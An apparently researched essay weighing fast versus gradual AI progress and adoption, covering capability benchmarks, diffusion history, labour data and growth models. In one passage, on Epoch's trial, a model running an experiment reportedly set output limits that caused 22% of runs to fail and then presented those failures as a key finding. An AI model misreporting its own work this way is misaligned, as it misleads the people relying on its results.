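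However, multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress. The statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could explain some of the rapid growth while models' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes, but not the jump from 5 hours to 12 between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

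### The mathematics of 2026

Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that others have since verified the proof independently. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. AI had already solved another by September, with a computer-checked proof.

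These proofs were part of a larger wave that included the hundreds of machine-written papers OpenAI posted in October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, reports that the model had already helped solve long-unsolved mathematical problems and scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The Riemann result is a proof about infinitely many zeros, so AI could not have produced it just by searching through cases, which is sometimes enough to find a counterexample.

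Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. That may be true of some of them, but the article appeared before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years. A weaker objection is that a person worked with Claude on that proof, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

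Proofs are good evidence of what a system can do at its best, but a system can produce them without being reliable. Suppose a system proves a given theorem in only 5% of its attempts, and a computer program can check each proof. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, and the user can discard the failures without reading them. A hospital that asks the same system for a diagnosis has no program to check the answer, so a 5% success rate would be useless.

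Achievements also vary greatly in their effect on the world. Number theorists had already worked out many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it was true, so proving it changes little outside mathematics for now. AI systems also found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software in 2026. Finding them may be a lesser intellectual achievement, but any organisation that runs the software has to respond.

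### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tests reliability directly. It has 136 questions that most people find easy, with three close variants of each. One question asks how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, the researchers calculated how often a model would answer a question and its three variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

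| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on four tries out of four | Correct on all 16 tries across four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop follows from arithmetic. If a model that is right 97.8% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 92.4% of the time, so its mistakes must be concentrated on a few questions. Its chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries was 97.9%, almost the same as its chance of being right all four times. The best model therefore keeps getting the same few questions wrong when it tries again, whereas Flash-Lite often gets a question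 right once and wrong the next time.

The exam's results favor humans less than its title suggests. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, but that figure is inflated because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved. They also chose questions that some model had got wrong, and nobody tested whether people could get 16 in a row right. The exam shows that models make mistakes that look absurd to people, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent.

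Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning does little to help. When Gemini 4 Carbon spent more effort on each answer, its consistency rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual questions. An employer might therefore reasonably trust a model with a long calculation before trusting it to count boxes in a photograph.

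### Epoch's trial on its own work

Epoch AI tests how useful models are by giving them tasks its own employees do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 such tasks in October. Graders checked each result against a list of what Epoch would require from an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

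That doesn't put AI two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it met may have been the easy ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment run by GPT-6 Astra, which set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employee who submitted this would have to redo the experiment, and a manager in a hurry might not notice the problem.

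Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

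That preference is a serious weakness. In mathematics, a system can make a hundred attempts and keep the good one because a program can check each of them. A model that can't tell which work is better can't use the same method on a research article.

Still, the "none on any task" result understates what AI can do at Epoch. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an organisation removes tasks as soon as AI can do them, the remaining list will always contain only tasks AI can't do. Epoch is also one small research institute, and work that falls short of its standard can still save time if someone corrects it.

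### Why success depends on checking

Sceptics argue that AI does best where tasks are clearly specified and answers are easy to check. Easy checking helps developers train models, as Salvaggio argued about AI research. It also helps users, who can tolerate an unreliable system if they can catch its mistakes.

METR's November update, which added tasks that call for judgement, supports this view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

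Automatic checks can also miss much of what matters. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bugs from public software projects, and a model passes if its fix satisfies the project's tests. METR showed passing fixes to maintainers of such projects, who would have rejected about half, according to METR's *Notes*. The agents that wrote the fixes date from March 2026 or earlier, so the share may have changed. But maintainers also care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project, which the tests don't measure.

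*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work. It uses data published by OpenAI and Google on how long the tasks are that AI completes in their own research work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons are not direct measurements, and they extend into the range where METR's test was least reliable. METR also expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude, so a factor of 40 is not surprising.

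A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If capability at real work doubled every three to four months, as it does on METR's tasks, it would be only 15 to 20 months behind. The size of the gap therefore matters less than whether it is growing. Naam reports that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. A growing gap would be much stronger evidence for gradualism than the factor of 33, but Naam's evidence covers only four months at one company.

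Visual tasks such as counting are an exception to the explanation based on checking. Counting the mugs in a picture is clearly specified and very easy to grade, yet the best models still make most of their mistakes on Humanity's First Exam in counting and similar visual tasks. Easy checking makes a skill easier to train, but it doesn't guarantee that models will acquire it.

### How quickly the gaps have closed

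The best reply to the sceptics is that many similar gaps they pointed to in the past closed within months. ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. This result looked like good evidence that AI depends on familiar material and can't learn something new as people do.

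By October OpenAI had reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and in November ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both runs used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. MindStudio, a software company, explains that the adapter preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, which older models in OpenAI's comparison could not do. This is a reasonable test of a product that normally works like that, but it makes the scores hard to compare. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same setup.

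Even 79% is a large improvement in eight months, and it refutes the idea that a score near zero on an unfamiliar test shows a lasting limit. ARC Prize itself warned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games also have a clear criterion for success, so the improvement doesn't refute the sceptics' argument about checking.

Cotra predicted in January that the frontier time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but judged that far too conservative within weeks, after Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.2 was consistent on 74% of the question groups, compared with 50% for Fable 5.1. On Epoch's own work, the top score rose from 65% in October to about 82% in November, if the two rounds are comparable, though OpenAI's flagship scored 65% in both.

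Test scores also reflect a selection effect, because researchers design new tests around what current models get wrong. Scores therefore almost have to start low, and they often rise quickly. A low score on a new test is thus weaker evidence against AI capability, and the later gains are less impressive. Work such as designing a useful evaluation may be different, since nobody has an easy way to train models on it. A first result of zero useful designs can't settle whether it is different, because ARC-AGI-3 scores also started near zero.

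### Older sceptical claims

By 2026, several well-known claims about the limits of AI had turned out to be wrong. In 2021 Bender, Gebru and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots" that stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to their meaning. Whether the models understand anything is a separate question, but the description has failed as a guide to what they can do, because they have helped to prove a conjecture that nobody had proved before. That proof also contradicts the claim that AI can only recombine existing knowledge, unless "recombine" is defined broadly enough to include most original mathematics.

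Deep learning has produced most of the enormous improvement in AI capabilities since 2022, when Gary Marcus wrote that it was "hitting a wall". A narrower claim, that larger models trained only to predict text would not be enough, has held up better, since much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and giving models tools.

Other doubts have survived in a weaker form. Models still sometimes answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition has changed. Such errors made up 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. This is a real flaw, but a far less serious one than being unable to reason about anything new.

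The claim that high test scores overstate usefulness at work is much better supported, both by Epoch's trial and by the rejected software fixes. So is the claim that models lack judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing and whether their own work is any good. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Mollick writes that the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer about simple errors. Humanity's First Exam shows that simple errors remain in visual tasks, but Mollick's description fits Epoch's results well. A manager can easily spot a miscounted mug, but might need as much expertise as the author to notice that a polished report has missed the main point.

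## How technology spreads through institutions

An AI system that met Epoch's standard on every task would still change little until organisations chose to use it and rearranged their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change rests mostly on how long that takes. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect the effects to be slow "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". The argument runs roughly as follows:

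1. AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Several stages separate a new AI method from large effects on society, and each has its own speed limit.
3. Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so a better system doesn't remove them.
4. With earlier technologies of this importance, such limits took decades to overcome.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find their thesis almost tautological. The first two steps of their argument are, but the third is a substantial claim about what very capable machines could not do, and most of the dispute is about that claim.

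Narayanan set out the stages in slides for a World Bank conference. The table follows them, with a few words of explanation added.

| Stage | Example | How researchers measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation in products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of people working with and without the product | Products need to be reliable as well as capable |
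| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People take time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, uses an example from legal practice to distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. The next version of a language model is an invention, and a legal research tool built on it is an innovation. Diffusion requires many law firms to adopt the tool, and they may then have to rethink how they train junior lawyers and what they charge clients for.

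### What slows adoption

Safety is the most obvious limit on adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning that predict people's behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime, to make decisions about them. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

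The need for safety also slows learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars took over two decades to go through a similar process, since developers could send them into harder traffic only as they became safer. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. On this view, the delay arose because AI learned inefficiently from data, and that could improve.

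A developer of self-driving cars also has to show that they are safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. Driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, a hundred cars would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and ten thousand would need less than seven weeks. Faster learning doesn't reduce the mileage, but the time depends heavily on how many cars a city will accept before they have been shown to be safe.

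Another limit is tacit knowledge, which people in an organisation have but never write down. An experienced purchasing manager may know which supplier's promises to discount and which internal rule everyone ignores, and a model can't learn this from the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will have to learn such things through use, separately in each industry and sometimes in each organisation. Firms may also refuse to share the sensitive data that would help. It seems that better AI could overcome this limit, because a good new employee learns most of this knowledge within a year. A system that learned on the job as well as a person could do the same, and the firm could then copy the system.

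Better AI is less likely to remove the delays caused by liability and regulation. A doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice can still face a malpractice claim, and a lawyer who cites cases that a chatbot made up has to answer to the judge. Both therefore have to check the output, which takes up some of the time saved. Regulators add further requirements for medical devices in the United States and for high-risk AI in the European Union. Narayanan and Kapoor mention American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Better equipment has long been available, so more capable AI wouldn't solve that problem by itself.

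Finally, organisations have to change how they work. Suppose a bank takes two days to write up a loan application and then waits eight weeks for valuations and approvals. An AI that does the writing in a minute shortens the process by only two days. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is typical, because earlier software has already delivered many of the easy gains and the remaining bottlenecks are hard to remove. Competition can also cancel out the benefit. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many motions, neither client is better off and the judge has more to read.

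### How factories electrified

The best-known case of reorganisation is the switch from steam to electric power in factories, which the economist Paul David studied in a 1990 paper. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning a long overhead shaft, with belts running from the shaft to each machine. Because the layout had to fit the shaft, owners built upwards to keep machines close to the engine. The whole shaft turned even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken belt or shaft could stop a large part of the plant.

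At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. Creative Strategies' *AI Is Our Electricity Moment* notes that this brought only modest gains, and some people concluded that electricity had been oversold. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, usually on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the others. But this required new buildings, and people had to learn by experiment how to run them.

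Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan developed practical light bulbs around 1879, and the first central power stations opened soon afterwards, but American factories took about forty years to adopt electric power widely. Buteau's *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* cites David's figures for 1899, when electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories and only 3% of homes had electric light. Motors did not reach half of factory power until around 1920. In Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018), the economist Chad Syverson similarly says that at least half of American factories remained unelectrified until 1919. Manufacturing productivity then grew much faster in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

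Factory owners had good reason to wait before electrifying. Their old plants still worked, so replacing them early would often have lost money, and power from the utilities became cheap only in the 1910s. Fast-growing industries tended to electrify first because they were putting up new buildings anyway.

Some of these reasons don't apply to AI. A company can use it on the computers it already owns, with no building to replace, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Companies still need to discover better ways of working, although new firms can start with a design that suits AI, as new factories did with electricity. If those firms take customers from established ones, the technology can spread even if the old firms never reorganise.

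The delays also seem to be getting shorter. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam took nearly 50 years to show up in productivity statistics, and electricity took about 40. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's paper, describes his comparison of the computer of 1990 with the dynamo of 1900, which would have put the computer's productivity gains around 2010. But DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, dates them to the late 1990s, little more than 25 years after the first microprocessor. These are only three cases, too few to establish a law, and their starting dates are debatable, but they make a delay of ten or fifteen years for AI quite plausible. That would be at the very bottom of what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "decades".

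### Models as social technology

Another reason to expect institutions to matter is that AI may itself resemble an institution more than a machine. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. Markets, bureaucracies and language models all make information usable by discarding much of it. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number. A government file reduces a person's life to categories that officials can act on. A language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing into a form that other people can query.

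Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe institutions as the setting into which AI arrives, whereas Farrell and colleagues treat AI as an institution itself, whose consequences depend on how it combines with others. Publishers, libraries, copyright and scientific journals made print what it is, and they took centuries to develop. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on AGI instead treat institutions as impurities that the technology will dissolve. They see AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution".

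This comparison is a useful correction to forecasts that leave institutions out, but it is not strong evidence for slow change. It gives no timetable, and Farrell and Shalizi themselves trace the social sciences to the "enormous shocks" of earlier stages. The comparison also depends partly on their view that it is a category error to treat large models as developing into self-motivated agents, and that view is harder to defend for systems that work alone for hours.

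### How fast people have taken up AI

People adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a series of representative American surveys, found that 40% of adults used it within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for the PC. A later round found that 45% of people aged 18 to 64 used it by late 2024. Among those with jobs, 27% had used it for work in the previous week, but only 10% used it every workday. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Newswav's *AI adoption outpaces institutions*, puts generative AI adoption at 53% within three years.

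Narayanan and Kapoor think these figures measure the wrong thing. In the 40% survey, AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which implied a labour productivity gain of 0.125% to 0.875%. This assumes that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more. At that rate, using AI for a fifth of all working hours would raise productivity by 5%. Spread over ten years, that would add about half a percentage point a year to growth, which would be very welcome but would hardly transform society.

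The AI Futures Project answers that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. People spend a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it changed retailing. The group also cites the American tariffs of April 2025, whose odd formula matched what several chatbots recommended. If an official got the formula from a chatbot, which the government denied, one short session affected trade with most of the world. Counting hours of human use also leaves out a growing part of the work, because an agent may run all afternoon after five minutes of instruction.

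The comparison with the PC has another flaw. A co-author of the surveys told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that generative AI probably spread quickly because people already had computers and internet access, whereas early PCs were big and expensive. Its quick start therefore shows that the cost of equipment, an old cause of delay, has mostly gone, but it doesn't show that people now change their habits faster. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* accounts for technologies spreading faster over time. Extending that trend to 2022 predicted an adoption time of around ten years, give or take five, and Epoch thinks AI is probably spreading faster than that.

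Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence has not held up well. They objected to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, because it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. More than a billion people now use AI, so the slowdown did not last. They also reported in 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried its reasoning models on any given day, almost a year after their release. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, so a product change removed, almost at once, most of a barrier that had looked like people's slowness to learn.

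Most barriers inside companies are probably harder to remove. WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps* reports a Gallup survey in which about four in ten American workers used AI on the job, and fewer used it often. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution considers this pace of adoption fast by historical standards, but says the real gains come from changing how an organisation works, which takes longer than installing an app.

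### Software output and young workers

Software should be among the first industries to show large effects, because programmers took up AI early and code is easy to test. The AI Futures Project cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 62% of programmers said they already used AI to code, and a statement by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that AI writes 30% of the company's code. But writing more code doesn't necessarily produce much more software. Suppose that writing code is a third of the work of releasing a program, and that AI makes it three times as fast. The whole job then takes seven-ninths as long, so a company can release only about 29% more programs.

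Narayanan and Kapoor's account gives reason to expect this kind of gap, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. AI could narrow the gap by helping with those steps too, but users would still have limited attention for new programs.

Counts of code changes are a poor guide to AI's effect on the software industry, because programmers who are ordered to double their output can split their work into smaller changes. Counts of releases can understate the effect, because each release may be larger or better than before. How much people use the new software would be a better measure, since it is closer to what they gain from it.

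Evidence of AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. In France, the Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible drop in total employment there. A Statistics Canada study, covered by Head Topics in November, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in occupations with little exposure to AI.

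The Canadian result is a reason to be cautious about the other two. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and employers who expect a weak economy usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young people most. Comparing occupations removes only some of this effect, because exposed industries such as software had also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic. The American gap is still large, though, and AI plausibly caused part of it. If so, AI is already affecting who gets a first job, less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

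That is faster than a strict reading of "decades" would suggest, but gradual change would also begin this way, with firms replacing fewer of the people who leave. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) considers whether AI is "normal". As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his view, the American economy still looked normal in the spring, with average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. This does not rule out a later acceleration, since both camps expect the effects to be gradual at first.

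### Ways around the limits

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious adopters, but that the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years evaluating a sepsis tool while its doctors quietly ask ChatGPT about their patients. The group cites studies in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. It believes this happened because AI is so general, and in some ways so humanlike, that a lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal, without installing a new system.

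Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys lump together very different uses. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This is so far below 76% that the surveys must have used different questions or reached different doctors. Individuals can go around their institutions, as the AI Futures Project says, but a doctor who privately double-checks a treatment plan doesn't change how many patients the hospital can treat, and that kind of change takes a long time.

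A more serious objection is that AI could do much of the work of its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, a sufficiently capable AI could study how a company works, rewrite its software, train its staff and handle the paperwork for regulators. At present, people do most of this. OpenAI, for instance, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their business. If AI took over that job, it could serve thousands of companies at once, and a shortage of people who know how to reorganise work would no longer slow adoption.

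This would weaken some limits more than others. It would help a great deal with tacit knowledge and redesigning work, and somewhat with safety, since AI could plan tests and analyse the results. It would help least with liability and law. The AI Futures Project suggests that laboratories with superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. That is possible, but it depends on officials and voters going along, and they may instead respond with stricter rules. The argument also depends on AI being much better at judging its own work than the systems in Epoch's trial, which could not reliably tell a good report from a bad one.

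The strongest objection to the thesis is that AI companies themselves can adopt AI quickly. They face little regulation of their internal work, their staff are expert users, and they can try a new model the day it is ready. An intelligence explosion inside these companies would not have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt AI. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is consistent with this objection regardless of how much of the speed-up AI caused.

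Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because they believe the most important bottlenecks to building and using powerful AI are external. Among other things, AI would need knowledge that only comes from drug trials, economic policies and other experiments on people, which society will not let developers speed up without limit. This is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory could cure most diseases in a month, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could build AI far better than people at programming, mathematics or finding security flaws, where a computer can give quick feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

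The limits on adoption do not protect against misuse either. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal group can use a new model to break into a hospital's computers years before the hospital learns to use the same model to treat patients. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a separate argument about misuse, based on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability and on how well society prepares. Their economic forecast could be right even if the dangers arrive quickly.

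### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

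The main agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* concerns "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. Before such systems exist, the article's five writers all expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology. They expect people to move to other tasks when AI automates one, and industries to hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems. If someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, they agree that the result will not be normal. They also expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

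They also agree on much of the policy. They all think that alignment, the problem of getting AI to behave as people intend, is unsolved, and they would not let current AI run critical systems on its own. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what the companies are doing. They all think spreading useful AI through the economy is generally good and a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

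Some of their shared predictions already look too cautious. They thought AI might match the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on that benchmark in November 2026 with a setup adapted to it. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make that doubtful, although people worked on some of the most important proofs. Their prediction that AI might still fail at an ordinary job such as booking a flight in 2029 remains plausible, because the best models perform so unevenly.

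Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have moved further from the statement since signing it. At the time, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, and they expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows down. That is an easier milestone than strong AGI, but few people who expect it so soon would also expect 2029 to look much like 2025.

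The remaining disagreement is about where strong AGI could come from. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think that companies could reach it by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build it inside a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the world, only as fast as people let it into their work. They expect that for at least the next 50 years, people will do many jobs better than the best AI. They say that strong AGI in wide use by 2035 would show their view was wrong.

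## Economic growth when some work cannot be automated

The economy could keep growing at an ordinary pace even if firms adopted AI quickly, as long as the work AI took over was not the work that limits output. Forecasts of AI's effect range from less than 1% in total over ten years to growth of 30% a year or more. Much of the difference comes from what forecasters assume about the work machines can't do.

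Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, set the threshold for a singularity at 20% annual growth, which would double output in less than four years. American output normally grows by 2% or 3% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list several forecasts near or above the threshold. Dario Amodei has suggested 10% to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more.

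The economists Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7% a year, which would already be extraordinary for a rich country. An economy that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

### Nordhaus's tests

Production needs workers, energy and materials as well as information, so cheaper computing can keep raising growth only if firms can use it in place of other inputs. Economists measure how easily firms can do this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about σ% more computing per worker. As the price of computing falls, firms spend a growing share of their budgets on it if σ is above 1 and a shrinking share if σ is below 1. In the second case, further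 improvements in computing eventually add little to growth.

In Nordhaus's model, a σ above 1 means that the share of income going to the owners of capital approaches 100%. Output then becomes almost proportional to capital:

Y ≈ c·e^(ht)·K

Here K is capital, h is the yearly rate at which technology makes capital more productive, and c is a constant. If people invest a share s of output, and one ignores wear and tear, output grows at the rate

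h + s·c·e^(ht)

The second term rises exponentially, so growth keeps accelerating even though h never changes. Output remains finite at every date, as in Kurzweil's double exponential. Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant workforce, an h of 10% and a σ of 1.25, and growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income fell towards zero, but their wages were growing by 200% a year by year 80 because total income grew faster than their share shrank.

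Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015. He published a later version of the paper in 2021. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses three of the tests, and its results were last updated on 1 July 2026.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour (σ above 1) | Ambiguous | Dropped, as hard to measure promptly |
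| Productivity growth accelerates | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped, as the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but slowly | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped for now, for lack of regular data |

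In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. That share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that rate Nordhaus expected it to reach this level around 2100, give or take 20 years. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The Stanford researchers added other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. They rate two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and see "no decisive evidence" overall. Even the two strong results provide little evidence about AI, because both are shares that have simply continued an old upward trend. The method can count such a trend as strong evidence because it compares recent data with each indicator's 2010 level.

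### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Thorstad's example of the computer program, which gets only ten times faster when nine-tenths of its running time disappears, applies to any process. If a machine eliminates only half the time, the process runs twice as fast. In general, eliminating a share p of the time speeds up the whole by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. It applies to a whole economy only if workers can move to the tasks that machines can't do. If machines take over nine-tenths of all work and the people who did it can switch to the remaining tenth, output can rise tenfold. If they can't switch, output will stay near its old level because no more people will be doing the remaining work than before.

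Output can still grow quickly before it reaches such a limit. A tenfold increase would mean growth of 16.6% a year if it took 15 years, and about 26% a year if it took ten. A bottleneck that caps output at ten times its starting level therefore allows a decade of explosive growth followed by a slowdown. If half the work can't be automated, the economy can only double, which over 15 years would mean growth of only 4.7% a year.

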